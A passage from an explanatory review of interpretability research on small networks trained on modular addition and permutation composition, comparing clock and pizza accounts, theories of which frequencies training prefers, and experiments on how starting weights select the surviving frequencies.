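where the phases φ and ψ determine which tokens the neuron responds to most. Suppose every neuron at a given frequency has the same phase for both inputs, so that ψ = φ. The expression then becomes

cos φ · (cos θa + cos θb) − sin φ · (sin θa + sin θb)

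The phase varies from neuron to neuron, but every neuron receives a mixture of the same two sums in brackets. These sums are twice the coordinates of the midpoint between the two tokens. The points for all pairs of tokens fill a disc, which is the geometry of the pizza algorithm.

If the two phases are independent, the sums no longer form, and the neurons together preserve all four coordinates: cos θa, sin θa, cos θb and sin θb. Any position of the first token on its circle can occur with any position of the second, so the pairs of positions form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Adding the two cosines together and the two sines together flattens this torus into the disc.

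A clock would need a third shape, a single circle on which each pair of tokens sits at the angle of its sum. Simple neurons cannot produce this circle because they add a wave in a to a wave in b, whereas the circle requires multiplying them. The theorem assumes simple neurons, which already excludes clocks from the first layer, so evidence against clocks has to come from measurements.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues made the most direct measurement by downloading Zhong and colleagues' own networks, Model A and Model B, and looking at the neurons belonging to one frequency in each. In both networks, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation in what these neurons received. Model B, which the original comparison had classed as a clock, had the same disc as Model A. In a network with concatenated inputs, by contrast, four dimensions each accounted for about 25% of the variation,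 as a torus requires.

A simple neuron responds most strongly when a = b if its phases are equal, and to some other pair if they are not. To compare large numbers of networks, the team trained them from random seeds, picked neurons at random, and recorded which pair activated each one most. The distribution of these pairs, which they call a phase alignment distribution, shows how closely an architecture's neurons cluster around the diagonal a = b. As a check, they repeated the analysis using the centre of each neuron's activity instead of its peak.

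The paper's results describe a study of 703 networks drawn from the four architectures, apparently in total, but two of its appendices specify 703 networks of each architecture, which would make 2,812.

In networks that add the embeddings, neurons lay on or very near the diagonal. In both attention designs, they lay mostly close to it, with some spread, and in the concatenating design they were scattered across the map. The team measured these differences with maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they diverge. Between constant and learned attention, it was 0.0237 for the peaks and 0.0181 for the centres, though an appendix table lists 0.0338 and 0.0210 for the same comparison. By either pair of figures, the two attention designs are much closer to each other than to the concatenating design, from which they differ by 0.17 to 0.21.

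The difference between the attention designs is small but unlikely to be due to chance, according to significance tests. The networks with learned attention also trained with three times the learning rate and 25 times the weight decay of those with constant attention, which could have enlarged or reduced the difference that attention itself makes.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also examined networks with up to three layers, using a method that counts holes. A disc has no holes, a circle encloses one, and a torus has two independent loops around a hollow interior. The first layers of both attention designs mostly had discs, and later layers had discs or circles. Concatenating networks went directly from a torus to a circle. They conclude that all four designs compute the same map from a torus to a circle, and that three of them flatten the torus on the way.

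The torus also explains a result that had puzzled Zhong and colleagues. When they tried concatenated inputs, they found very high distance irrelevance and logits similar, but not identical, to a clock's. A torus lacks the disc's weak centre, so signal strength does not depend on the distance between the tokens. A network can therefore have the distance irrelevance of a clock without multiplying anything in attention.

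### What the older measures still detect

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recalculated Zhong's two measures for their own networks. They computed gradient symmetricity over every combination of inputs and candidate answer instead of a small sample. Networks that add embeddings scored like extreme cases of the pizza algorithm, and networks that concatenate them scored at the opposite extreme. The two attention designs fell in between and overlapped, so neither measure could always distinguish them. The team concludes that the measures actually detect whether the neurons' two phases match.

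Their appendices also contain the distances between architectures on each measure. Larger numbers mean a bigger difference, and comparisons are safest within a row.

| Measure | Constant and learned attention | Constant attention and added embeddings | Constant attention and concatenated embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak of neuron's activity | 0.034 | 0.097 | 0.199 |
| Centre of neuron's activity | 0.021 | 0.058 | 0.213 |
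| Gradient symmetricity | 0.775 | 1.273 | 1.350 |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.208 | 0.753 | 1.226 |

In every row, the two attention designs are closest to each other, which supports the team's case. The team describes the distances between these designs on the older measures as small, but in its table it labels the 0.775 for gradient symmetricity, one of those measures, a "very strong difference". Gradient symmetricity separates the two populations, even though it can't classify every network.

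The middle column shows that constant attention also differs from simply adding the embeddings. A possible reason is that, in the architecture Zhong and colleagues describe, a bypass carries the second token's embedding around the attention layer, so the hidden neurons receive the sum of the two embeddings plus an extra copy of the second.

Model B has a disc like a pizza's but low gradient symmetricity. Both can be true because the disc describes what the neurons receive for the 3,481 actual pairs of tokens, while gradient symmetricity involves moving an embedding slightly, to a position that no token occupies. With learned attention, such a move also changes the shares of attention, so the two inputs can have different effects even when the actual pairs lie on a disc.

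The first layer also contains some clocks. In another appendix, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues report that a few neurons in networks with learned attention combine a simple wave with a wave in a + b. They describe attention as a weak non-linearity that can do some multiplying, but not enough to supply all the neurons. This agrees with Nanda and colleagues' finding that only two of the four attention heads in their network multiplied.

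Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues state their conclusion more strongly in the full paper than in a workshop abstract. In the full paper, they write that the clock circuit is theoretically plausible but does not occur naturally in practice. In the abstract, *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, they say that both attention designs contain both elements, with pizza neurons in the first layer and clock-like products in later layers and in the logits. The abstract's milder claim fits their data better.

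Zhong's group does not appear to have published a reply, and other researchers have not settled on one view. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) cites the clock and the pizza as proof that a task can have several algorithmic solutions, but also cites the Chinese Remainder account as unifying them. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026), a study of how networks transfer knowledge between languages, still describes the standard modular addition network as a clock.

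### When two computations count as the same

Much of the disagreement is about what "algorithm" should cover. Zhong and colleagues apply it to the way a network processes each circle. McCracken and colleagues apply it to the whole network's strategy of combining several frequencies until one answer stands out. They draw on the neuroscientist David Marr, who distinguished the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses, and the physical means that carry it out. In their view, earlier researchers disagreed because they compared networks at different levels without saying so.

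The right level of description depends on its purpose. The Chinese Remainder account predicts that a trained network will have neurons tuned to a few frequencies, whatever its attention rate, and it rules out a network that has merely memorized the table. Only the finer description predicts that Models A and B respond differently when someone deletes all but one of their circles. More networks count as the same under a coarser description, and at the coarsest level all networks with perfect accuracy do.

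The dispute is partly about wording, but also about what the networks compute. Zhong and colleagues held that networks with learned attention multiply their inputs before the hidden neurons receive them, and that this separates Model B from Model A. The disc in Model B is evidence against this at the level where they drew the distinction, in what the hidden neurons receive. The remaining difference between the models is one of degree, in how the logits respond to each input, and it changes with the attention rate.

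Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, try to make such comparisons precise. They count two explanations as equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other, and they tie each explanation to a chosen level of detail because definitions without one gave pathological results. Their method scores how hard it is to tell apart the internal representations of two groups of networks.

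They tested it on the task of deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six procedures, four that sort the list and two that count its entries, and made 100 networks for each. The score averaged 0.43 among the sorting procedures and 0.01 between sorting and counting procedures. Two different procedures can therefore be much more alike than either is to a third. A graded score like this would suit the clock and pizza algorithms better than a verdict of "same" or "different".

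### The same dispute over permutations

A similar argument arose over networks that learn to combine permutations, the rearrangements of a set of objects. Five objects have 120 permutations, and the network is given two of them and must find the single permutation that equals performing them in sequence. Unlike in addition, the order of the inputs matters.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, explained these networks with representations, which assign each permutation a matrix so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to performing their permutations in sequence. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations of a circle, so this account extends the clock algorithm to other tasks. They found that the network's embeddings worked as look-up tables that gave each permutation's matrices in a few key representations.

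In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied the same task and came to a different conclusion. They noticed that almost every neuron took only a few distinct values, and that these matched cosets. For example, the 24 permutations that move the first object to the third place form a coset. If the next permutation moves whatever is in the third place to the fifth, the combined permutation moves the first object to the fifth place. Knowing the cosets of the two inputs can therefore narrow down the answer without any matrices.

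Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found a structure that connects the two explanations and shows that each described a real feature of the same weights. The matrices move points in space, and the networks use sets of points that the matrices only shuffle among themselves. For five objects, one such set is five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four dimensions. Part of a neuron's input depends on which of these five positions a given point moves to, so it can take only five values, one for each coset, even though the network's weights encode a matrix representation.

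Wu and colleagues also tested the explanations objectively, by writing programs that use an explanation to calculate a guaranteed minimum for a network's accuracy without trying every input. If the explanation leaves out something important, the guarantee becomes weak or useless. Their combined explanation did better than the earlier ones. With it, they could guarantee at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained, and the program ran three times as fast as checking every input. With the earlier explanations alone, they could not get a useful guarantee for any network.

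Wu and colleagues reconciled the two accounts by adding detail that both had missed, whereas McCracken and colleagues reconciled the accounts of modular addition mainly by leaving out details on which those accounts differ. McCracken and colleagues also treat the coset result as a refutation of the representation account. Wu and colleagues' result suggests that the two are compatible, and *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) credits Wu and colleagues with unifying them. McCracken and colleagues further conjecture that networks learning any group operation (a broad class of tasks that includes both addition and permutations) will use exact or approximate cosets. This conjecture is largely untested, since they trained networks only on modular addition.

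### Why architecture cannot settle the question of history

All these comparisons change the architecture, and therefore what the network can easily compute. Lowering the attention rate weakens the part that can multiply two inputs directly. Concatenating the embeddings lets each neuron treat the inputs separately. If a different solution then appears, the simplest explanation is that the change made that solution more efficient or easier to find. Every run with the new architecture might reach it, regardless of its starting weights or what the network had learned before. Architecture can therefore have a strong effect without any path dependence.

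Some results in the sweep suggest that chance also plays a part. Finding a pizza at width 1024 took several attempts, and clocks and pizzas both occur near the boundary. But Zhong and colleagues drew a new attention rate for every run, and often a new width, so two runs that ended differently also differed in architecture. *Math for AI safety* (2026) reports that which representations a permutation network learns varies from seed to seed, and that how often training selects each one is an open problem. Isolating the effect of history requires networks with the same architecture, data and training settings that differ only in their starting weights or in what they learned earlier.

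## What theory says training should prefer

If a fixed property of the solutions, such as the size of their weights, determined which one a network learns, every run with the same task and architecture would end with the same solution. Researchers have proposed several such properties, which explain why networks arrange numbers in circles and, less exactly, how many circles they use. But because of a symmetry in modular addition, none of them can explain why one network learns frequency 14 and another learns frequency 9.

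### Larger scores from the same weights

A network that already answers every training pair correctly can still lower its loss by increasing its logits, which makes its answers more confident. Larger logits need larger weights, which weight decay penalizes. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* that weight decay therefore favours efficient circuits, meaning those that produce a given logit with the smallest norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights).

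Differences in circuit efficiency can explain grokking. A memorizing circuit has to store every training pair, so it needs a larger weight norm to produce a given logit as the training set grows. A generalizing circuit already handles new pairs, so its norm doesn't have to grow. Above some critical training set size, the generalizing circuit is more efficient, and if it also forms more slowly, the network memorizes first and generalizes later. Varma and colleagues checked the premise by comparing networks trained on random labels, which can only be memorized, with networks that had generalized. The norm needed for a given logit rose with training set size in the memorizing networks and stayed constant in the generalizing ones.

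They also predicted that grokking could be reversed. They trained networks on the whole table for addition modulo 113, then continued training them on only a small part of it. When that part was well below the critical size, accuracy on the rest of the table fell from 100% to almost zero. The drop came at the same size for every strength of weight decay they tried. The theory predicts this because the strength does not affect which circuit is more efficient. However, on the same small training sets, networks that had once generalized ended with a lower training loss than networks that started from random weights, so training from random weights had not found the best available solution.

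The same reasoning applies to a choice between several generalizing circuits. Suppose they all produce the same logits on the training data, and circuit i needs a norm of Pᵢ to produce one unit of logit. In a ReLU network with κ layers of weights, multiplying every weight by c multiplies the output by c^κ. Weight decay penalizes the square of the norm, so w units of logit cost

w^(2/κ) · Pᵢ²

If κ is below 2, the penalty rises faster than the output, and the solution with the lowest penalty uses all the circuits in unequal amounts. If κ is above 2, each additional unit of output adds less penalty than the one before, and the solution with the lowest penalty uses only the most efficient circuit. If two circuits tie for most efficient, the theorem does not determine which one the solution uses. Circuits with different frequencies do not quite meet the theorem's conditions, because they give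 different logits to the wrong candidates, and a network can gain by combining them.

The theory depends on weight decay, but grokking sometimes happens without it. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent itself has a similar effect, but they acknowledge that their explanation is incomplete.

### The largest margin

A network's margin on a question is the gap between its score for the correct answer and its highest score for a wrong one. The network's overall margin is the smallest of these gaps. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) worked out which networks have the largest overall margin for the size of their weights in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*. They relied on an earlier theorem that as the penalty on large weights approaches zero, the best solution of the training objective approaches this maximum.

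Their network has one hidden layer, no attention and no embedding. Each neuron has a weight u for every first input, v for every second input and w for every candidate answer. For inputs a and b, it adds

(u_a + v_b)² · w_c

to the score of candidate c. Morwani and colleagues proved that if p is an odd prime, every largest-margin network has two properties. The weights of each neuron follow waves of a single frequency, and the network as a whole uses every frequency from 1 to (p − 1)/2.

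Training should prefer single-frequency neurons because they contribute more to the gap. A neuron's average contribution is a sum over frequencies, and each term multiplies the strengths of that frequency in u, v and w. Dividing the neuron's weights evenly between two frequencies reduces each strength to 0.71 of its original value, and each product of three strengths to 0.35. The two products add up to 0.71, so the neuron loses 29% of its contribution.

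The case of p = 7, which has only three frequencies, is enough to show why the network uses all of them. A candidate that is off by d gets cos(2πkd/7) from frequency k:

| Frequencies in use | Right answer | Best wrong candidate | Gap per frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 1 and 2 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 3 | −0.50 | 1.17 |

With all three frequencies, every wrong candidate scores exactly −0.5, so all are equally far from the right answer. The gap per frequency is the fair comparison because the norm in the proof sums the cubes of the neurons' sizes. A neuron's output also grows with the cube of its size, so a given amount of output adds the same amount to the norm however many frequencies produce it.

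Morwani and colleagues trained networks with this norm, and the networks came close to the theoretical maximum and used all the frequencies. In the ReLU networks they trained with ordinary weight decay, the strongest frequency accounted for about 90% of the sum of a typical neuron's squared input weights, so the prediction about single neurons held approximately.

The prediction about whole networks fails for many networks in the experiments. For example, Nanda and colleagues' network used only 5 of its 56 frequencies. The proof does not cover that network's attention, trainable embedding, ReLU neurons, partial training set or sizeable weight decay.

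The efficiency formula suggests that the embedding may determine how many frequencies a network uses. A ReLU network with one hidden layer and no embedding has κ = 2, so its weight-decay penalty is proportional to its output, and splitting that output among more frequencies doesn't raise the penalty, as in the proof. A trainable embedding raises κ to 3. Splitting a given output equally between two frequencies then multiplies the penalty by 2^(1/3), or about 1.26, so an extra frequency is worthwhile only if it lowers the scores of wrong answers enough to compensate. This could explain why McCracken and colleagues saw fewer frequencies when they added an embedding, but it is only a conjecture.

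### One circle or every frequency

Tan, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Neural Collapse*, compared the opposite extreme, a network with a single circle, with the arrangement predicted by neural collapse, a general theory of classifiers. The theory predicts that a network with K possible answers ends training with K output vectors that are all equally far apart. Three such vectors point to the corners of a triangle, and four point to the corners of a tetrahedron. The general shape, called a simplex, needs K − 1 dimensions, while a circle needs only two.

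The largest-margin solution also has the geometry of a simplex. At p = 7, it gives the right answer a score of 3 and each wrong answer a score of −0.5. The ratio of wrong to right is −1/6, as a simplex with seven corners requires. Tan and colleagues were therefore in effect comparing one frequency with all of them.

They added the nuclear norm of the weights to the classification loss as a penalty. Weight decay amounts to the same penalty when a network builds its output matrix by multiplying two trained matrices. The simplex separates the answers better, but its advantage in loss approaches a constant as K grows, while its extra penalty grows roughly in proportion to K. In their example with K = 97, the circle's loss is 0.236 higher than the simplex's, but its penalty is 13.9, compared with 96.5 for the simplex. The circle therefore has the lower total once the coefficient on the penalty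 exceeds about 0.003 (0.236/82.6).

The network in the example is very unconfident, however. Its circle has an average loss of about 3.8, compared with 4.6 for random guessing among 97 answers, whereas trained networks have losses close to zero. A single circle could get that close to zero only with very large weights, because neighbouring answers are less than four degrees apart. Tan and colleagues also start by observing that their own networks' output weights end up in two dimensions, and they do not consider solutions with a few circles, which many experiments find. Their calculation explains why weight decay discourages using every frequency, but it does not predict how many a network will keep.

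### How many frequencies are enough

McCracken and colleagues estimated that number with a simple model. They suppose that a network draws m frequencies at random and gives them equal strength, so the right answer scores m. They then ask how large m must be for the right answer to lead every wrong one by more than a fraction δ of m, with probability at least ρ. For modulus n, their theorem requires

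m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For n = 59, a 90% chance of success (ρ = 0.9) and a lead of half the maximum score (δ = 0.5), the numerator is 8.16 + 3.22 = 11.37 and the denominator is 1.84 − 1 = 0.84. Their ratio is 13.6, so 14 frequencies are enough. Doubling the modulus would add fewer than two frequencies.

Trained networks use far fewer. Zhong and colleagues' Model A, which also adds modulo 59, has only three main circles. This is consistent with the theorem, because the bound is sufficient but not necessary. The proof overstates the risk because it adds up the regions where different wrong candidates come too close to the right answer as if those regions never overlapped. It also has to allow for unlucky draws, while a trained network needs only one good combination. If Model A's three frequencies had equal strength and scored candidates as a clock does, the right answer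 would score 3 and the best wrong candidate would score 1.94, which is 35% lower.

The required lead is arbitrary too, because any lead produces the right answer and larger weights can widen it. If we require only a 50% chance of a lead of about 16%, the condition becomes m > ln n. For n = 59, ln n is about 4.1, so five frequencies are enough. McCracken and colleagues call the calculation a heuristic and say it is unclear which values of ρ and δ best describe real networks.

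### Why the addition table produces waves

These results compare finished solutions, but Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, tried to derive the waves from the training data. In the full table, when the first input is 3, the answer is always the second input moved three places round the circle. Other first inputs move it by other amounts, so the statistics that drive early training consist of shifts. Shifting a wave produces the same wave with a different starting point, and waves are the only patterns that every shift preserves in this way. So early in training, each frequency within a neuron develops almost independently of the others.

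Let r be the strength of one frequency in a neuron. If the frequency is equally strong in the neuron's three sets of weights and their phases line up, Wang and colleagues' equations reduce to

rate of change of r = C·r² − λ·r

where C is a constant and λ is the strength of weight decay. A frequency weaker than λ/C shrinks, and a stronger one grows faster and faster. Without weight decay and with C = 1, a strength that starts at 1 reaches 10 after 0.9 units of time, while one that starts at 1.1 reaches 110. A 10% lead has become an elevenfold one. The starting weights therefore select the frequency that dominates a neuron, and weight decay eliminates neurons in which no frequency is strong enough. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) had already described this competition as a lottery ticket mechanism, but according to Wang and colleagues, that analysis assumed from the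 outset that waves were the right patterns to study.

Wang and colleagues tested their equations on addition modulo 7. They ran a simplified model and a real network of 50 neurons from the same starting weights. About half of the neurons developed a dominant frequency, and the model correctly predicted which one in 93% of those cases. Guessing among the three possible frequencies would succeed a third of the time. They also applied the method to XOR, an operation on binary digits, where it predicted a different set of patterns, and the trained network developed them.

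The derivation assumes small starting weights, neurons whose response is smooth near zero (which excludes ReLU), and training on the full table. It describes only the part of training in which its leading terms dominate. Training on part of the table adds an error that averages zero over possible training sets but can change which solution is favored in any one of them. Wang and colleagues' bound on the variance of this error is about nine times as large when training uses 30% of the table as when it uses 80%.

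### Why these criteria cannot choose a frequency

Multiplying every token by 3 modulo 7 turns, for example, 1 into 3, 2 into 6, and 3 into 2. Every correct sum stays correct, because 3(a + b) = 3a + 3b. For instance, 2 + 4 = 6 becomes 6 + 5 = 4, which is also true modulo 7.

Suppose a network has learned the table, and we give each token t the weights that belonged to token 3t (mod 7), both as an input and as an answer. The new network also answers every question correctly. It contains the same numbers in a different order, so its norm, margin and loss over the full table are unchanged. But a token that sat at the angle 2πkt/7 now sits at 2π(3k)t/7. Frequency 1 therefore becomes 3, frequency 2 becomes 6, which is the mirror image of 1, and frequency 3 becomes 9, which is equivalent to 2.

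For any prime p, some multiplier turns any given frequency into any other. A criterion that depends only on the full addition table and treats all tokens alike therefore cannot favour one frequency. Tan and colleagues' theorem, for example, shows that embeddings form a circle but allows any frequency. Rewriting the addition table in terms of frequencies also gives them equal weight, since the result is a three-way table with equal entries on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (Yarotsky, Golikov and Gusev, 2026) analyzes training on targets of this form.

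In any single run, the starting weights happen to favour some frequencies, which can break the tie. The training split can also break it, because multiplying by 3 usually turns a partial training set into a different one. These chance effects should cancel out over many seeds, which is why McCracken and colleagues' networks showed no preference for any frequency with the prime modulus 89. With a composite modulus, no multiplier turns a frequency that shares a factor with the modulus into one that does not, so the symmetry allows a preference like the one they saw with modulus 66.

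The symmetry does not rule out a preference between the clock and pizza algorithms, because reordering the tokens does not change the computation. A fixed criterion could favour the same algorithm for every seed, but none of these theories includes a comparison of the two by such a criterion.

Nor does the symmetry make all combinations of frequencies equal. At p = 13, there are six frequencies and therefore 15 pairs. If both members of a pair have equal strength, the right answer scores 2, and the pairs fall into three groups:

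| Pairs | Best wrong score |
|---|---|
| 1 and 5, 2 and 3, 4 and 6 | 0.69 |
| Six pairs, including 1 and 3 | 1.01 |
| Six pairs, including 1 and 2 | 1.45 |

Multiplying the tokens can turn a pair of frequencies into any other pair in its group, but never into a pair from another group. Differences between groups may explain why Varma and colleagues found that efficiency varied considerably between seeds. They suggested that some sets of frequencies are more efficient than others. McCracken and colleagues also found signs of a preference among combinations. Modulo 91, networks that had learned frequency 2 were less likely to have learned 1 or 4. At p = 13, the worst group consists of pairs like these, in which one frequency is double the other.

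A margin criterion would select the first group in the table, but the three pairs in that group are equally good by this criterion, and each of the six frequencies appears in exactly one pair. Theory can therefore predict the family of solutions and rank combinations within it, but not which member a particular run will reach.

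## Changing the starting weights: which frequencies survive

Renumbering the tokens turns any frequency into any other, so something in each run must determine which frequencies the network uses. The starting weights are the obvious candidate. Ding, Guo and colleagues ran the first controlled test of this in *Survival of the Fittest Representation* (2024). They kept the task, architecture and training settings fixed, changed the strength of particular frequencies in the starting weights, and recorded which frequencies the trained networks used.

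### From 29 circles to a handful

The network adds modulo 59, which makes 29 frequencies available. The embedding gives each token a list of 128 random numbers. The network joins the lists for the two inputs end to end and passes them through two layers of 100 hidden neurons each. Training uses 80% of the table, lasts 30,000 steps and includes strong weight decay, so that the network generalizes quickly.

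Ding and colleagues measured how much of each frequency k the embedding contains. If E_t is the list of numbers for token t, then

signal of k = ‖ Σ_t e^(−2πikt/59) E_t ‖²

The signal at frequency k is large if the tokens' positions vary in step with a wave of that frequency. Random positions contain a little of every wave. With 128 random numbers per token, the standard deviation of the signals across frequencies is only about 9% of their average, so even the strongest frequencies start only slightly ahead of the others.

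A random embedding of this size also contains a perfect circle for every frequency. To extract one, a network can compute two weighted sums of each token's numbers, one for the cosine and one for the sine. Each sum has 128 adjustable weights and must give the correct value for only 59 tokens, so suitable weights always exist. When Ding and colleagues froze the embedding at its random values and trained only the rest of the network, the test loss was much lower when each token had more than 59 numbers than when it had slightly fewer.

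With a trainable embedding, only three to five circles survived. The signals of the others fell almost to zero, and their tokens collapsed into the centre. Ding and colleagues compare the frequencies to species that compete for limited resources. More circles survived with longer lists or a larger p, and fewer with stronger weight decay. Without weight decay, every frequency survived and the network did not generalize. The number also depends on the network's design. In *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025), recurrent networks, which read their inputs one after the other, kept six to eight frequencies.

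### Giving one frequency a head start

To separate the effect of the embedding from other chance effects, Ding and colleagues trained 50 networks from each of ten starting embeddings, giving each network new random weights in the other layers and a new training split. For each embedding, they calculated how often each frequency survived. The correlation between a frequency's initial signal and its survival rate was 0.85. The outcome of a single run is harder to predict than these rates, because each rate averages over 50 runs and the same embedding can lead to different survivors.

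The experimenters then changed the starting strength of one frequency in the embedding and left the others alone. The frequency survived nearly every time when it started far above the average, and rarely when it started far below. This is stronger evidence than the correlation because the experimenters created the difference in starting strength.

In another experiment, Ding and colleagues initialized embeddings with one frequency at full strength, a second at a chosen fraction of that strength, and the remaining 27 at almost zero. The strongest frequency always survived, and the second survived more often the closer its starting strength was to the first's. In some networks, one of the other 27 recovered, which the researchers could not explain.

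The experimenter's encoding of the numbers can also determine how strong each frequency is. In *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025), a network was trained on addition modulo 20 with inputs whose encoding contained frequencies 1, 3 and 5 at strengths of 10, 5 and 2.5. The network learned the frequencies in order from strongest to weakest.

Ding and colleagues also found that early changes in the signals helped predict which frequencies would survive. Weight decay shrank all the signals during the first four steps, but frequencies that shrank less were more likely to survive. A linear classifier that used the initial signal and this early change predicted survival with 83.8% accuracy. If three to five of 29 frequencies survive, predicting that every frequency will die is right 83% to 90% of the time, and Ding and colleagues do not report whether they gave the classifier equal numbers of survivors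 and non-survivors. The experiments that changed the signals directly are better evidence.

### Why one circle is not enough

A clock with a single circle could in principle answer every question, but none of Ding and colleagues' networks settled on one. When they deleted circles from a trained network, it failed with one circle left, still had a high loss with two, and reached almost zero loss with three. This might only show that the network had come to rely on all three, so they also tried to train networks with fewer circles from the start. They first trained a network normally, noted its strongest frequencies, and then removed most frequencies from the same starting embedding:

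| Frequencies left in the starting embedding | Result of training |
|---|---|
| The strongest survivor | Other frequencies reappeared, and the network ended with four circles |
| The two strongest survivors | Two circles were enough for a loss of about 10⁻⁷ |
| One random frequency | The network struggled and ended with at least three circles |
| Two random frequencies | The network struggled and ended with at least three circles |

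Ding and colleagues conclude that the choice of circles is not arbitrary, because the two fittest are sufficient and two random ones are not. But a random pair may also fail because its frequencies combine poorly, as some pairs do modulo 13. In a clock that adds modulo 59 with two equally strong frequencies, the right answer's lead over the highest-scoring wrong one is about twelve times as large with frequencies 1 and 9 as with frequencies 1 and 2. Because the surviving pair, unlike the random pair, had already worked together in a trained network, the experiment cannot separate the fitness of individual frequencies from how well they combine.

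### Equations for the competition

Ding and colleagues also looked for equations that describe how the signals change. They began with the Lotka–Volterra equations, which ecologists use to model predators and prey. These contain products of two population sizes. With 29 frequencies, each equation has 435 such products. The equations fitted the data almost perfectly, but errors quickly accumulated when the team used them to recompute a whole run.

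A simpler version without products worked better:

rate of change of xᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ xⱼ + bᵢ

Here xᵢ is the signal of frequency i. A positive aᵢⱼ means frequency j helps frequency i grow, and a negative aᵢⱼ means frequency j hinders its growth. The equations still matched the signals reasonably well when a fitting method called Lasso set most of the coefficients to zero. Some pairs of frequencies helped each other and others competed.

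Ding and colleagues fitted these equations to signals recorded during a run, using only the first 1,000 steps because weight decay accounts for nearly all later changes in the embedding. The coefficients are not derived from the task or the training rule, so the equations do not explain why one frequency helps or hinders another.

### The race inside each neuron

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* starts from the training rule instead. Its theory covers a network with no trainable embedding, small starting weights, and hidden neurons that square their input. Each neuron has one input weight per token, shared by both inputs, and one output weight per candidate answer. Both sets of weights start as random mixtures of all frequencies.

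Consider one frequency in one neuron, with w = 2πk/p as before. Its part of the input weights is a wave α cos(wt + φ), and its part of the output weights is a wave β cos(wc + ψ). The strengths are α and β, and the phases φ and ψ set where each wave peaks. When the neuron squares the sum of its two inputs and multiplies the result by the output weight, one of the terms is proportional to

α²β cos(w(a + b − c) + 2φ − ψ)

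This term peaks at the right answer only if the output phase is double the input phase (ψ = 2φ). Yip and colleagues found the same doubling of angles in trained networks. The misalignment D = 2φ − ψ measures how far a frequency is from this condition.

While the weights are small, training changes the three quantities approximately as follows:

rate of change of α = 2pαβ cos D

rate of change of β = pα² cos D

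rate of change of D = −p(4β − α²/β) sin D

Under the first two equations, a well-aligned frequency grows and one with a misalignment above 90° shrinks. Under the third, the misalignment moves steadily towards zero if α and β start equal. Better alignment speeds up growth, and larger waves align faster, so a frequency that gets ahead early pulls further ahead.

Suppose three frequencies in a neuron start with equal strengths and with misalignments of 0°, 60° and 120°. The third shrinks at first, until its misalignment falls below 90°. Solving the equations shows that by the time the first frequency's output wave has grown a hundredfold, the second's has grown about ninefold and the third's has not doubled. At this stage the frequencies do not affect one another, so none gets ahead by suppressing the others. The paper proves that with equal starting strengths, the frequency with the smallest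 misalignment comes to dominate the neuron with high probability. Starting stronger also helps a frequency.

The paper calls this a lottery ticket mechanism, after the hypothesis that a large random network already contains small subnetworks that could learn the task on their own. Here, a ticket is the starting strengths and misalignment of one frequency in one neuron. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026), the same team, He, Wang and colleagues, extended the proof to a broad class of tasks that includes permutations. They also proved that every frequency is equally likely to win a given neuron in tasks where the order of the inputs does not matter, such as addition.

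Because each neuron settles on a frequency separately, a wide network will almost certainly use all of them. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, a network with 512 neurons learned to add modulo 23, which has only 11 frequencies. Each frequency ends up in about 47 neurons on average, and the chance that any ends up in none is negligible. The trained network did use all 11. A new seed would change which neurons carry which frequency, but not the set of frequencies in the network.

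Ding and colleagues' networks kept only a few frequencies, probably because all the neurons in each network depend on one trainable embedding. If a frequency fades from the embedding, it becomes harder for every neuron to use. The starting weights can therefore determine which frequencies a whole network uses only if the network drops some.

A single ReLU neuron trained without weight decay does not always settle on one frequency, even if it responds to at least one pair of inputs at the start. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (Memana, 2026) shows this, answering a question from the research agenda behind *Math for AI safety*. It gives starting weights with which the neuron responds to only one pair, and training soon stops it from responding to any. Its weights then stop changing, with every frequency equally strong. With p = 59, each of the 29 frequencies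 has about 3.4% of the total.

Nearby starting weights also fail to produce a single frequency, so this failure has a probability above zero, though Memana does not estimate it. An appendix drafted by the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol adds neurons that stay active but memorize a single entry of the table. These results show that the lottery theorem's conclusion does not hold for every ReLU neuron, the type used in most experiments. They do not contradict the theorem itself, which assumes neurons that square their input.

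### From memorized answers to clean waves

The lottery account applies to training on the full table. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* also followed a network trained with weight decay on 75% of the table, and divided the network's grokking into three stages.

In the first stage, which lasted about 2,200 steps, the network memorized its training pairs. It also got about 70% of the test pairs right, but only because it treated a + b and b + a alike and had seen those pairs in the opposite order. It failed on pairs it had seen in neither order. The frequencies competed as they do with the full table, but the missing data distorted the result, leaving each neuron with one frequency beginning to dominate and remnants of others.

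In the second stage, fitting the training data continued to strengthen the dominant frequencies while weight decay removed the remnants. The test loss fell sharply. By about step 10,000, the training loss was so low that it had little further effect. Weight decay then caused most of the remaining change in a slow third stage, as test accuracy approached 100%.

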